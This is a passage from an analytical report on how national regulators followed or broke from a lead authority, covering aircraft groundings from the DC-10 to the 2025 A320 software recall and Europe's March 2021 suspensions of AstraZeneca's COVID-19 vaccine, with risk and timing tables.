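Automatic acceptance ended, at least for the MAX and among authorities able to do their own reviews. A full review of an airliner takes engineers and test pilots that most countries do not have. Robert Ditchey, an aviation expert whom Izri and Boutilier interviewed, said that a regulator's influence tends to grow with the size of its country's fleet, and that EASA and the CAAC have far more influence with Boeing and the FAA than Canada does. By the same reasoning, the loss of trust made large authorities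 more independent, while small ones had to choose which other regulator to rely on.

There is little more recent evidence on this. Criticism of the FAA at home has continued. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes an urgent recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board made in June 2025, after a bird strike, about a device in the MAX's engines that could let smoke into the cockpit or cabin. That dispute is about how quickly the FAA acts, and foreign regulators could agree with the criticism and still accept the FAA's certificates. The clearest sign that they still follow its lead in an emergency came in January 2024, when the FAA was the first to ground part of the MAX 9 fleet.

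## Aircraft groundings led by the regulator that certified the design

In several other recent groundings, the certifying regulator acted first and foreign regulators followed. The FAA led the groundings of the Boeing 787 in January 2013 and of part of the 737 MAX 9 fleet in January 2024. EASA led in November 2025, when airlines had to repair thousands of Airbus A320s before flying them again. In each case the main legal instrument was an airworthiness directive, and much of the coordination came from how countries treat one another's directives.

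### How an airworthiness directive takes effect abroad

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition found in one aircraft and likely to exist in others of the same design. Most require airlines to inspect or modify something by a deadline, and the aircraft keeps flying in the meantime. If the deadline is "before further flight", the directive grounds every affected aircraft until mechanics have done the work.

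Countries differ in how they apply the certifying regulator's directives to aircraft on their own registers. Since October 2009, directives from the country that designed an aircraft have applied automatically to Australian-registered aircraft of that type, according to *Airworthiness directives* (2019), a circular from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). Before then, Australia wrote its own directives for foreign designs, some duplicating the originals and others imposing rules that no other country had, according to CASA's *Review of legacy airworthiness directives unique to Australia*.

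Europe has had a similar rule since EASA's *Decision No. 2/2003 of the Executive Director of the Agency* (2003). A foreign directive applies on the day it takes effect unless EASA decides otherwise. EASA's *FAQ n.19480* (2019) says the agency can do so by issuing either a different directive or a statement that it will not adopt the original. The FAA writes a separate directive for foreign aircraft but may incorporate the other regulator's text.

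Manufacturers' own bulletins have a weaker status. The certifying regulator is required to share safety information only if it has made that information mandatory, as Brazil pointed out in ICAO's *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022). Many countries still choose to make some bulletins mandatory.

Where a country automatically adopts the certifying regulator's directives, its own regulator has to justify disagreeing with the experts if it grounds an aircraft before a directive is issued, but has to justify letting the aircraft fly afterwards. Australia's regulator, CASA, says the design country's authority is usually best placed to understand a defect, so CASA departs from its position only for local reasons or when it believes the authority has left the danger uncorrected. CASA also gives weight to the authority's decision not to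 issue a directive. This kind of deference helped keep the Boeing 737 MAX flying after the Lion Air crash.

When thirty countries automatically adopt an FAA directive, their agreement is no further evidence that the directive is right. They mislead nobody, unlike the followers in an information cascade, because everyone knows they are relying on the FAA's judgment. But they also all repeat the FAA's mistakes.

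### The 787: a grounding without a fix

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The FAA began a review of the aircraft's critical systems but said the plane was safe. On 16 January an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in western Japan after a battery warning and a strange smell. The two airlines stopped flying their 787s that day, which were 24 of the roughly 50 in service.

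US transportation secretary Ray LaHood was still telling reporters he would not hesitate to fly on a 787, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 787s grounded in US. Jets at risk for battery fires*. The FAA grounded the plane a few hours later, less than 24 hours after the emergency landing, according to NYCAviation's *FAA Orders Airlines To Stop Flying Boeing 787* (2013).

The order covered only six aircraft, all belonging to United Airlines, but the FAA recommended that other regulators do the same, according to Boeing (2013). By 11 that night, India's regulator had told Air India to stop flying its 787s, and Japan's had said it would order its airlines to ground theirs. LOT of Poland cancelled its first 787 flight home from Chicago after the outbound flight landed. Skift reported that an EASA spokesman said Europe would follow the American order. Qatar Airways grounded its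 787s on Thursday, and soon all eight airlines with the aircraft had done so, according to the BBC's *Dreamliner*.

The FAA did not know why the batteries had failed. Its order, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), told airlines to modify the battery system "or take other actions" using a method approved by the agency, but the agency had not yet approved one. A columnist at the aviation news service AIN considered the grounding prudent but objected to a directive that prescribed neither an inspection nor a repair.

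Ali Bahrami, who managed the FAA's transport aircraft office at the time, signed the published version. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after two battery failures that killed nobody, but six years later he and his colleagues waited three days after a second fatal crash. Investigators in 2013 could examine two burnt batteries, while in 2019 the FAA had to infer a common cause from a satellite track. Grounding six American aircraft also cost far less than grounding 72. It is hard to tell how much each difference mattered, but the 787 order weakens Elwell's argument that the FAA should identify the problem before grounding a fleet.

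Boeing added protections to keep cells from overheating, stop heat from spreading between them and prevent a fire if it spread anyway, although investigators still had not established what made the batteries fail. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the country's transport ministry assessed the changes in close cooperation with the FAA. It allowed flights again on 26 April 2013, 100 days after the grounding and a week after the FAA had approved the new design. Japan had nearly half the fleet and both of the failed batteries, so it had more reason than any other country to set its own terms, but it accepted the same repair.

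### The MAX 9, the A320 and the MD-11

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Alaska grounded all 65 of its MAX 9s soon afterwards. The FAA ordered the grounding of affected aircraft the next day in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), which applied automatically in Europe. The order covered about 171 aircraft worldwide, most of them belonging to Alaska and United, so few foreign regulators had much to decide.

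According to AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s*, the FAA said that the inspections would take four to eight hours per aircraft, which suggested a stoppage of a few days. A timeline by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 shows that Alaska Airlines cleared 18 of its aircraft on 6 January because mechanics had checked their door plugs during recent maintenance. The airline soon had to withdraw them again. The FAA did not approve final inspection instructions until 24 January, and Alaska resumed MAX 9 flights two days later.

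On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost height, with the autopilot still engaged. Airbus identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer as a possible cause and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt critical data. EASA says a software update had introduced the weakness. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) asked airlines to act immediately and announced that an EASA directive would follow. EASA issued it that day.

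The FAA issued a matching order on the same day. It incorporates EASA's directive with only a few changes to dates, definitions and permission for repair flights, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). India's regulator published its own order by the next morning, as The Free Press Journal's *DGCA Issues Airworthiness Directive Banning Operation Of Multiple Airbus A320 Family Models* (2025) reported. In Australia, which did not need to write its own order, CASA (2025) listed the directive under its EASA number.

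The suspension was mild, although the recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, which Airbus initially expected to take three hours to install, but some older aircraft needed new computers. The FAA estimated labour costs at $255 for each of about 550 American aircraft. Planes without the faulty configuration kept flying throughout, so ch-aviation (2025) reported that the type had not been grounded. Wizz Air finished its repairs by the morning of 29 November, while the Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus.

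The MD-11 grounding earlier that month fits the pattern only in part. On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 freighter crashed after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine and the pylon holding it came off. *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025) reported that both companies stopped flying the type before the FAA ordered a grounding on 8 November. According to *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* (Broderick, 2025), Boeing had also recommended a grounding, and the order gave investigators time to look for a cause without risking another crash. Like the 787 order, it did not specify a repair. But all three remaining operators were American, so the case provides almost no evidence of whether other countries would have followed the FAA. In April 2026 the congressman for Louisville urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026).

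| Aircraft | Trigger | Time from trigger to first regulator's order | Time from that order to general adoption | Aircraft affected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | Second battery failure, 16 January 2013 | Under 24 hours | About 24 hours | About 50 | 100 days |
| 737 MAX 9 | Lost door plug, 5 January 2024 | Under 24 hours | Immediate where adoption is automatic | About 171 | About 3 weeks |
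| Airbus A320 family | Sudden loss of height, 30 October 2025 | 29 days | Under 24 hours for the United States and India | About 6,000 potentially | Hours to a few days for most |
| MD-11 | Crash, 4 November 2025 | 4 days | No foreign operators | 84 at FedEx and UPS, plus a smaller operator's | Permanent ban under debate in April 2026 |

### Concorde and the DC-10

Relying on the certifying regulator works less well when two regulators certified the design. British and French authorities had certified Concorde jointly, and they disagreed after an Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris on 25 July 2000, killing 113 people. France grounded its Concordes at once. British Airways cancelled its flights that evening but resumed the next day and flew for another three weeks.

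Britain had some reason to keep flying Concorde after France stopped, since nobody yet knew the cause of the accident and the aircraft had carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal crash. Investigators then found that a burst tyre could by itself set off the sequence that destroyed the aircraft. Because of this finding, the British regulator said that it was about to withdraw Concorde's certificate, and British Airways stopped flying it on 15 August. Both countries then required the same main changes, including stronger tyres and linings for the fuel tanks, and both airlines resumed passenger flights on 7 November 2001.

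Regulators grounded the DC-10 together in 1979 but returned it to service at different times. On 25 May an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections. After these found more damage, it suspended the aircraft's design approval on 6 June, and foreign authorities grounded their own DC-10s. European authorities let theirs fly again from about 19 June under a joint inspection programme, more than three weeks before the FAA lifted its suspension on 13 July.

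American Airlines' mechanics had damaged the pylon by removing it and the engine as one unit with a forklift, a shortcut the manufacturer had not recommended. European airlines could plausibly argue that their aircraft had not been maintained this way. However, the FAA had also barred foreign DC-10s from US airspace, so European airlines could fly them to Asia or Africa but not to New York. In 1981 a US appeals court ruled that this ban had violated Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. The ruling came two years too late to help the airlines, but it strengthens the legal doubts about the airspace bans of 2019.

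### Why other regulators did not move first

The FAA's speed largely explains whether other regulators followed its lead. In 2013 and 2024 it acted within about a day of the incident that prompted the grounding. In 2019 Chinese airlines had to stop flying the MAX about 28 hours after the Ethiopian crash, while the FAA took about 85 hours to ground it. If the FAA had moved as quickly as it did for the 787 in 2013, it would have been among the first regulators to act, and most of the others would probably have followed it.

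The delay that matters seems to begin when the public learns of the danger. EASA's order came 29 days after the JetBlue incident, but no foreign regulator acted earlier because the incident had looked minor and few people outside the investigation knew about the software problem. Airbus and EASA announced the danger and the remedy on the same day, so ministers elsewhere never had to explain, as they had for three days in 2019, why they were letting people board an aircraft that their neighbours had grounded.

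Airlines also eased some of the pressure on regulators to act before the FAA. The Japanese carriers, Alaska, UPS and FedEx all grounded their affected aircraft before any regulator ordered them to. Once the most worrying aircraft are grounded, a regulator can wait a few hours for the FAA at little risk. Ethiopian Airlines also grounded its MAXs in 2019, but hundreds of others were still flying.

An identified defect helps, but the evidence does not have to be conclusive. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) cites sources who told Reuters that the link between the software and the JetBlue incident was possible but unproven when Airbus decided on its recall. When the FAA grounded the 787 in 2013, it knew which part had burned but not why. A ready repair is not necessary either, since neither the 787 nor the MD-11 had one. The difference between three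 hours for most A320s and 100 days for the 787 suggests that a repair matters more for how long a suspension lasts.

Restored trust in the FAA is a weaker explanation. Foreign regulators also trusted the agency at the start of 2019, yet they grounded the MAX before it did. The crisis also damaged the FAA's reputation more than it reduced their formal deference. On 3 June 2019, less than three months after grounding the MAX ahead of the FAA, EASA renewed its automatic adoption of foreign directives in *Decision N° 2019/018/ED of the Executive Director of the Agency* (2019). The crisis may have changed the regulators and manufacturers that initiate groundings more than the regulators that follow them. Industry executives quoted by Dawn saw Airbus's quick recall and public apology as a sign that manufacturers had learned from Boeing's experience.

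These cases are also an easier test than they first appear. The A320 repair was cheap, and US carriers operated most of the MAX 9s and all of the MD-11s. Only the 787 grounding required foreign airlines to park a large share of a fleet for months without a known repair, and it involved just 50 aircraft, at a time when airlines still had older planes to fly instead.

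## AstraZeneca's vaccine: the European suspensions of March 2021

Between 7 and 16 March 2021, more than half the countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) stopped giving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, altogether or from a single batch. The EMA, which had assessed the vaccine for all of them, advised them to continue. Its position was much like the FAA's after the Ethiopian crash, and it had similarly little success. But most of these countries resumed within days of the EMA's verdict on 18 March, whereas some regulators took more than a year to follow the FAA in clearing the MAX.

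### Common clots and a rare syndrome

Blood clots are common, and most form in the legs or lodge in the lungs. Anthony Harnden, deputy chairman of the United Kingdom's vaccination committee, put the number there at about 3,000 a month (Follain and Loh, 2021, *European health ministers to discuss AstraZeneca vaccine*). When a country vaccinates millions of people, some will therefore develop clots soon afterwards by coincidence.

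A few vaccinated people developed a much rarer condition, with clots in unusual places, often in the veins that drain blood from the brain, and a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Doctors expect someone short of platelets to bleed, and some of these patients were bleeding and clotting at once. The brain clots, known as cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, also occur without vaccination, but so rarely that a handful of cases can be a warning. Much of the disagreement in March arose because some authorities were counting all clots and others only these.

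### From one batch to most of the EU

Austria suspended a batch of the vaccine on Sunday 7 March, after a 49-year-old woman who had been injected ten days earlier died with multiple clots and a 35-year-old developed a clot in the lungs (Euronews, 2021). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg had stopped using the same batch by 9 March. On 10 March the EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) described a defect in the batch as unlikely and reported 22 cases of clotting among 3 million people vaccinated, a rate no higher than in the general population.

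On Thursday 11 March Denmark became the first of these countries to suspend all use of the vaccine, initially for 14 days. A 60-year-old Danish woman had died with a blood clot after a dose from the Austrian batch, according to Skydsgaard and Gronholt-Pedersen. The Danish Health Authority's *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021) said it was too early to tell whether the vaccine was responsible, but that severe side effects were unacceptable in a preventive treatment.

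Norway stopped using the vaccine the same day because of the Danish death. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Vaccination with AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 put on hold* reports that 121,820 people there had received it, and that the clots reported in Norway after COVID-19 vaccination were mainly in elderly patients, many with other illnesses. Iceland also stopped using the vaccine, and Italy withdrew one batch. The EMA repeated its advice that afternoon, now citing 30 cases among nearly 5 million people.

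On 12 March, Norwegian authorities announced an unexpected death from a brain haemorrhage, and on 13 March they received reports of three more people, all fairly young, with severe clots or brain haemorrhages. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Norwegian Medicines Agency notified of blood clots and bleeding in younger people* reported that the patients had low platelet counts. Bulgaria suspended the vaccine on 12 March, and Ireland and the Netherlands followed on 14 March. Ireland cited the Norwegian reports.

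Germany suspended the vaccine on Monday 15 March on the recommendation of the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, its vaccine regulator. Italy, France and Spain did the same within hours. Sweden and Luxembourg followed on Tuesday, according to CIDRAP's *Amid probes, more nations suspend AstraZeneca COVID vaccine*. Five days earlier, the Swedish regulator had seen no reason to change its advice.

Counts of the suspensions differ, partly because some include countries that stopped using only one batch. CIDRAP gives about 15 European countries. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU members, including Austria, which stopped using only one batch. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) puts 19 countries in the group that paused. It leaves out Denmark and Norway, which would bring the total to 21.

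The largest holdout was the United Kingdom, where 26 million people had received a first dose of AstraZeneca's or another vaccine. Oakes reported that the country's regulator said there were no more reported clots than would have occurred naturally. Prime Minister Boris Johnson saw "no reason at all" to stop. Belgium's health minister, Frank Vandenbroucke, called it a very good vaccine against a terrible disease. Poland was the only large EU country still using it after Monday, according to *Regulator Vouches for AstraZeneca, Despite Suspension by European Countries*. The Czech Republic, which had recently had the world's highest rates of infection and death, also kept using it.

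On Thursday 18 March the EMA's safety committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. It found no increase in clots overall and nothing wrong with particular batches, but said the vaccine might be associated with the rare clots. Germany, France and Italy resumed using it the next day.

### How both sides could cite the figures

By 15 March AstraZeneca had received reports of 15 clots in deep veins and 22 in the lungs, according to Medical Xpress (2021). The company set its reports against about 17 million people vaccinated in the EU and the UK and said that hundreds of cases would have been normal. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021) reported a much smaller number that was far more alarming, and the EMA's verdict, whose text AIFA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* reproduces, then found the same imbalance across Europe. (AIFA is Italy's medicines agency.)

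| Who, and when | Cases counted | People vaccinated | Cases expected without the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, 11 March | 30 clots of all kinds | Nearly 5 million | At least as many |
| AstraZeneca, 15 March | 37 clots in deep veins or lungs | 17 million | Hundreds |
| Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, 15 March | 7 severe brain clots with low platelets | 1.6 million | About 1 |
| EMA, 18 March | 12 brain clots in people under 50 | Under-50s among about 20 million | 1.35 |
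| EMA, 18 March | 5 cases of clotting in many vessels at once, in people under 50 | Under-50s among about 20 million | Fewer than 1 |

These figures can all be right, because a vaccine can cause a rare kind of clot without visibly raising the total number of clots. Seven brain clots make little difference to a total that includes every clot in the leg. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between the German figures and the EMA's early ones.

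Another reason the company's figure was weak evidence of safety is that it depended on doctors and patients choosing to report clots. If hundreds should have occurred by chance and only 37 were reported, the most likely explanation is that most went unreported.

The German figure was strong evidence against coincidence. If chance produces one case on average, it will produce seven or more about once in 12,000 times. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the institute singled out this condition after seeing the reports and might have noticed a cluster of some other rare disease instead. But even if it had been watching a hundred such diseases, the probability of a coincidence this large in any of them would have been less than 1%. The institute's expected figure, if anything, made the excess look smaller, because one case among 1.6 million people in 14 days is about 16 per million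 a year, near the top of the usual estimates.

Britain had reported fewer such brain clots, only three after some 11 million doses. One likely reason is age. Britain gave the vaccine to all adults, starting with the oldest, while Germany and several other EU states at first kept it for younger people because the trials had included few elderly ones. The EMA saw no similar excess of rare clots in older recipients. Countries that had been cautious about vaccinating the old had unknowingly given more of their doses to the people at greatest risk from the vaccine. Competent regulators relying on their own national figures could therefore reasonably disagree.

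### Did the other governments copy Germany?

The rush of suspensions on Monday and Tuesday can't settle this, because the governments may each have been responding to the same German figures. A better test is whether a government's view of the vaccine changed along with its decision.

On Sunday 14 March, Italy's medicines agency, AIFA, published *Unjustified alarm on safety of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). The next day, its *Precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) announced a nationwide ban "in line with similar measures adopted by other European countries" and mentioned no new finding. Reuters reported that Nicola Magrini, the agency's director, then told a newspaper that the vaccine was safe, that its balance of benefit and risk was "widely positive", and that the suspension was a political choice.

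*Europe's Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science* (Horowitz and Mueller, 2021) reports that Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, telephoned his Italian counterpart, Roberto Speranza, before Italy suspended the vaccine. According to an Italian official, Speranza then warned Prime Minister Mario Draghi that Italy would face unbearable public pressure if it alone used a vaccine that others considered too dangerous. Draghi spoke to Chancellor Angela Merkel before agreeing to the suspension. Italy acted almost entirely out of fear of blame, and the people involved were unusually open about it.

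France's medicines regulator, ANSM, recommended a halt on Monday, although the health minister, Olivier Véran, had seen no reason to suspend the vaccine the previous week. ANSM cited unexpected new cases in several European countries, but added that France had few cases and no deaths and that nothing yet pointed to the vaccine as the cause (*Suspension temporaire par mesure de précaution de l’utilisation du vaccin AstraZeneca*, 2021).

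Véran defended the decision in parliament on Tuesday. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Stratégie vaccinale*, he said that Europe had already concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but not whether some groups should stop receiving it. He said France could either keep vaccinating until the EMA reported or stop for 48 hours. Whether some groups should stop was a sensible question about the evidence, but in another answer the same day, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Stratégie gouvernementale contre la pandémie de covid-19*, he also said that France had to listen to all the members of the EU.

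Spain had some evidence of its own, a case of thrombosis that came to light that weekend, and several regions had already stopped using a batch of the vaccine. But Horowitz and Mueller report that Spain's main motive for the suspension was political. Its health minister, Carolina Darias, publicly cited very few but very significant cases and spoke of joining the countries that had already taken the precaution.

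The contrary view is that these governments were all responding to the same data. National regulators work together in the EMA's committees, so they had access to foreign case reports as well as their own, and the German count would have worried anyone who read it. A German official denied to Reuters that Berlin had pressured anyone and pointed out that Austria and Belgium had raised the alarm earlier, according to Business Recorder's *Political role under fire in European AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions*. This is a poor defence because both countries announced on Monday that they would keep using the vaccine.

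Belgium and Austria kept using the vaccine, although they had the same information as Italy and France and both border Germany. Their decision shows that the German figures left room for judgment and that the fear of standing out could evidently be resisted.

Jain and Lorgelly make a broader comparison between countries that paused and countries that did not, although their study was about vaccine uptake and did not try to explain who paused. The countries that paused were richer on average, with output per head of about $51,000 against $37,000, and scored higher on an index of democracy. Their rates of COVID-19 infection and death were not significantly different. Richer governments may have found it easier to obtain other vaccines, or democratic ones may have worried more about blame. But the countries that paused were also often neighbours, and with 28 countries these explanations are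 hard to separate.

Germany is the best example of a government acting on evidence. Spahn called the decision to suspend "professional, not political", and the regulator's record mostly supports him. On 11 March the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut had agreed with the EMA in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), after reviewing 11 clots of various kinds in 1.2 million vaccinations. It changed its position after seeing the cluster of rare brain clots, and the outside experts it consulted unanimously found a pattern.

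The institute says that brain clots were still within the expected range on Friday and that two new reports on Monday took them well above it. This is odd, because taken literally it means that five cases had been reported before Monday. With one expected, chance would produce five or more only about once in 270 times. Perhaps some of the five were reported over the weekend, or the institute had not yet compared reported and expected cases in this way. Critics also noticed that Merkel's party had suffered its worst results ever in two state elections that Sunday, but it is hard to see how suspending a vaccine during a slow vaccination campaign would have helped the party.

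Germany suspended the vaccine in response to new evidence, Italy followed other countries, and France and Spain did some of both. Critics who called the suspensions political were largely right about Italy's motives, but several of them were wrong about the vaccine. Italy had a respectable scientific reason to pause, but its own officials denied it. Giorgio Palù, AIFA's president, said on Tuesday that there was no danger and no epidemiological correlation, a day after Germany had published one.

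### Why the EMA's advice failed and its verdict worked

On 10, 11, 15 and 16 March, the EMA advised countries to keep vaccinating. It could not compel them, and they were already used to ignoring its advice. *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?* counts ten European countries that had earlier withheld the vaccine from people over 65, even though the EMA recommended it for that age group.

The EMA's reassurance was also about clots in general, when the concern was clots in the brain. The statement it issued on Monday, EMA (2021), mentioned that some clots had unusual features such as low platelets, but its comparison with the general population covered all clots together. A minister who had just heard about seven brain clots in Germany learned little from it. On Tuesday Emer Cooke, the agency's head, said there was still no indication that vaccination had caused these conditions. She was speaking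 only about proof of cause, but it sounded as though she was dismissing the German finding.

By then the agency had also promised to report on Thursday, which made it easier to stop. A government could suspend for three days and then cite the scientific review as grounds for resuming. Monday's statement even described the national pauses as a precaution taken in light of each country's situation, which put little pressure on governments to resume. A short halt also seemed unlikely to set vaccination back much. The EU had nearly eight million unused AstraZeneca doses, Véran described France's expected deliveries as tiny compared with what the company had promised, and Italy thought it could quickly make up the 200,000 vaccinations it would miss.

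The same deadline explains why these governments followed the EMA's verdict. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) stated that Germany had suspended the vaccine only until the EMA finished its evaluation. Italy and France had also tied their decisions to the evaluation, and on Tuesday President Emmanuel Macron and Draghi promised to resume very quickly if the EMA's conclusions were favourable. The governments would have found it awkward to reject the agency's answer after publicly handing it the question. According to AIFA (2021), Italy planned to lift its ban on 19 March as soon as a second EMA committee had given its opinion, and to restart vaccination at 3 p.m. Austria released its batch the same day.

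The EMA's verdict was more worrying than any of its earlier statements. On 11 March the agency had seen no indication that the vaccine caused clots. A week later it reported nearly nine times as many brain clots as expected in people under 50, yet most governments started vaccinating again. Their decision is easier to explain if they had lacked a joint answer they could all cite, one that openly acknowledged the rare clots, than if they had been responding mainly to the size of the risk. Denmark and Norway, which were investigating cases of their own, found the EMA's answer insufficient and kept their suspensions in place.

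### Judging the first movers

Scientists criticised the early suspensions. Stephen Evans, a drug safety specialist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, called the Danish and Norwegian decisions "super-cautious" and warned that it is hard to tell a side effect from a coincidence in voluntary reports. Guido Rasi, a former head of the EMA, told Open's *AstraZeneca vacino suspension* (2021) that the political decision to suspend was a mistake and that the domino effect had started in Germany.

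On 7 April the EMA concluded that unusual clots with low platelets should be listed as very rare side effects of the vaccine. Pugh and colleagues report that the evidence consisted of 62 brain clots and 24 clots in abdominal veins among roughly 25 million people vaccinated, or about one case per 290,000 people.

The first countries to suspend the vaccine deserve different amounts of credit for this. Austria wrongly suspected a bad batch. Norway acted on 11 March on the basis of one death abroad, before it knew of any local case of the syndrome, so it was partly lucky. Denmark had somewhat more evidence, because the woman who died there turned out to have had the unusual combination of clots, bleeding and a low platelet count. Germany had a proper statistical comparison, but it acted four days later and had the Norwegian reports as a guide.

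The early suspensions may also have helped produce the evidence. Norway asked its health workers to report suspected cases they had not yet passed on, and Cooke said publicity had brought the EMA additional reports, some from Germany. Doctors who had heard about the clots were more likely to connect a patient's headache with a vaccination two weeks earlier. The halts drew attention to the clots, though an urgent warning might have done so without stopping vaccinations.

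But delaying vaccination was also dangerous. Pugh and colleagues point out that the danger depends partly on how many people have to wait, how likely they are to die if infected, and how widespread the virus is. Their figures allow a rough estimate. In the week ending 5 March, 53 people aged 55 to 59 died with COVID-19 on their death certificates in England and Wales, or about 13 per million at that age. If vaccination prevented four-fifths of such deaths, each week of protection saved about ten lives per million. Germany's three deaths in 1.6 million vaccinations were about two per million. For people in their late fifties with no other vaccine on offer, a week's wait was therefore several times as dangerous as the clots, and most of them would still face the risk of clots when they were eventually vaccinated.

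For people in their twenties and thirties, the vaccine's risks could easily outweigh its benefits, since COVID-19 seldom killed them and the rare clots were concentrated among the young. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut noted that the patients with clots were not in the groups at high risk from the virus. Suspending the vaccine only for younger adults would have fit the evidence of mid-March better than suspending it for everyone or for no one, and within weeks several countries had adopted such age limits.

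## AstraZeneca's vaccine: restarts on different terms and effects abroad

The EMA's verdict of 18 March 2021 led most European countries to resume using AstraZeneca's vaccine, but they soon disagreed about who should receive it. On 7 April the agency listed the unusual clots as a very rare side effect and still recommended the vaccine for all adults. EU health ministers failed to agree on common guidance that day, according to Reuters' *Countries suggest age limits for AstraZeneca vaccine but still recommend it*, so each country made its own rule.

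| Country | After 18 March | After the EMA's finding of 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | All adults from 19 March; routine use only from age 60 after 30 March | Open to any adult who wanted it from early May |
| France | 55 and over from 19 March | Unchanged |
| Italy | All adults from 19 March | Recommended only for over-60s from 7 April |
| Spain | Ages 18 to 65 from the week of 22 March | Only over-60s from 8 April |
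| Sweden | 65 and over from 25 March | Unchanged |
| United Kingdom | All adults; never suspended | Another vaccine preferred for healthy under-30s from 7 April and under-40s from 7 May |
| Denmark | Still suspended | Dropped from the national programme on 14 April |
| Norway | Still suspended | Dropped from the national programme on 12 May |

Germany resumed giving AstraZeneca's vaccine to all adults, but restricted it again eleven days later. *AstraZeneca jab halted anew in Germany* (Shea, 2021) reports that Spahn and the 16 state health ministers stopped routine use in people under 60 after an emergency meeting, a day after Canada's vaccine advisers recommended a pause. In May, the vaccine's two largest users in Europe changed their policies in opposite directions. Germany opened it to all adults on the same day that Britain extended its preference for other vaccines to people in their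 thirties, according to the South China Morning Post.

Some of the new limits also reversed earlier ones that had kept the vaccine from older people. In early February Sweden had declined to give it to anyone over 65, as the BBC's *Covid* reported, but by late March it was giving the vaccine only to people aged 65 and over. Officials had a reason for each rule at the time, but the reversal could easily have confused older Swedes.

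Most governments waited for the EMA in March but not in April. On 9 April the European Commission asked the agency for an analysis by age. By the time the EMA's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) came out two weeks later, Italy and Spain had set age limits and Denmark had withdrawn the vaccine. The opinion set no age limit and left the choice to governments. Norway's member of the committee agreed with the opinion, but Norway dropped the vaccine 19 days later.

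### One risk estimate, several defensible rules

Norway's position was less contradictory than it sounds, because the EMA had compared the vaccine with no vaccine. The EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* put the risk of the unusual clots at about 1 in 100,000 and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults of every age, by a wider margin for older people and where infections were common. A health ministry had to compare the vaccine with the one it could offer instead, and consider how soon that one would arrive.

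Cambridge University's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication published *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* in 2021. It compares the clots reported to the UK regulator by 31 March with the intensive care admissions that vaccination would prevent over 16 weeks, assuming that the vaccine stops 80% of admissions. "Low" infection below means 2 new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the British rate in March 2021, and "high" means 20, roughly the peak of the previous winter.

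If people can have an equally good vaccine without the clot risk after a delay, waiting spares them all the clots but costs them part of the protection. The two balance when

delay in weeks = 16 × clots ÷ admissions prevented in 16 weeks.

For people in their thirties at the low rate, this is 16 × 0.8 ÷ 2.7, or nearly five weeks. The last two columns show the formula's results for the other ages.

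| Age | Clots per 100,000 vaccinated | Admissions prevented per 100,000, low infection | Admissions prevented per 100,000, high infection | Longest worthwhile wait, low infection | Longest worthwhile wait, high infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 22 weeks | 18 days |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 10 days | 1 day |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 | 4 days | Half a day |
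| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 | Under 2 days | A few hours |

Britain's first age limit follows almost directly from the risk figures. Among people in their twenties, at the March infection rate, clots caused by the vaccine slightly outnumbered the intensive care admissions it prevented over four months, so they could reasonably wait for another vaccine. A country with few infections and plenty of Pfizer's vaccine could use the same figures to set the limit at 50 or 60, because its fifty-year-olds would wait only a few days. A country in a bad wave with no other vaccine should have given AstraZeneca's to everyone, including the young.

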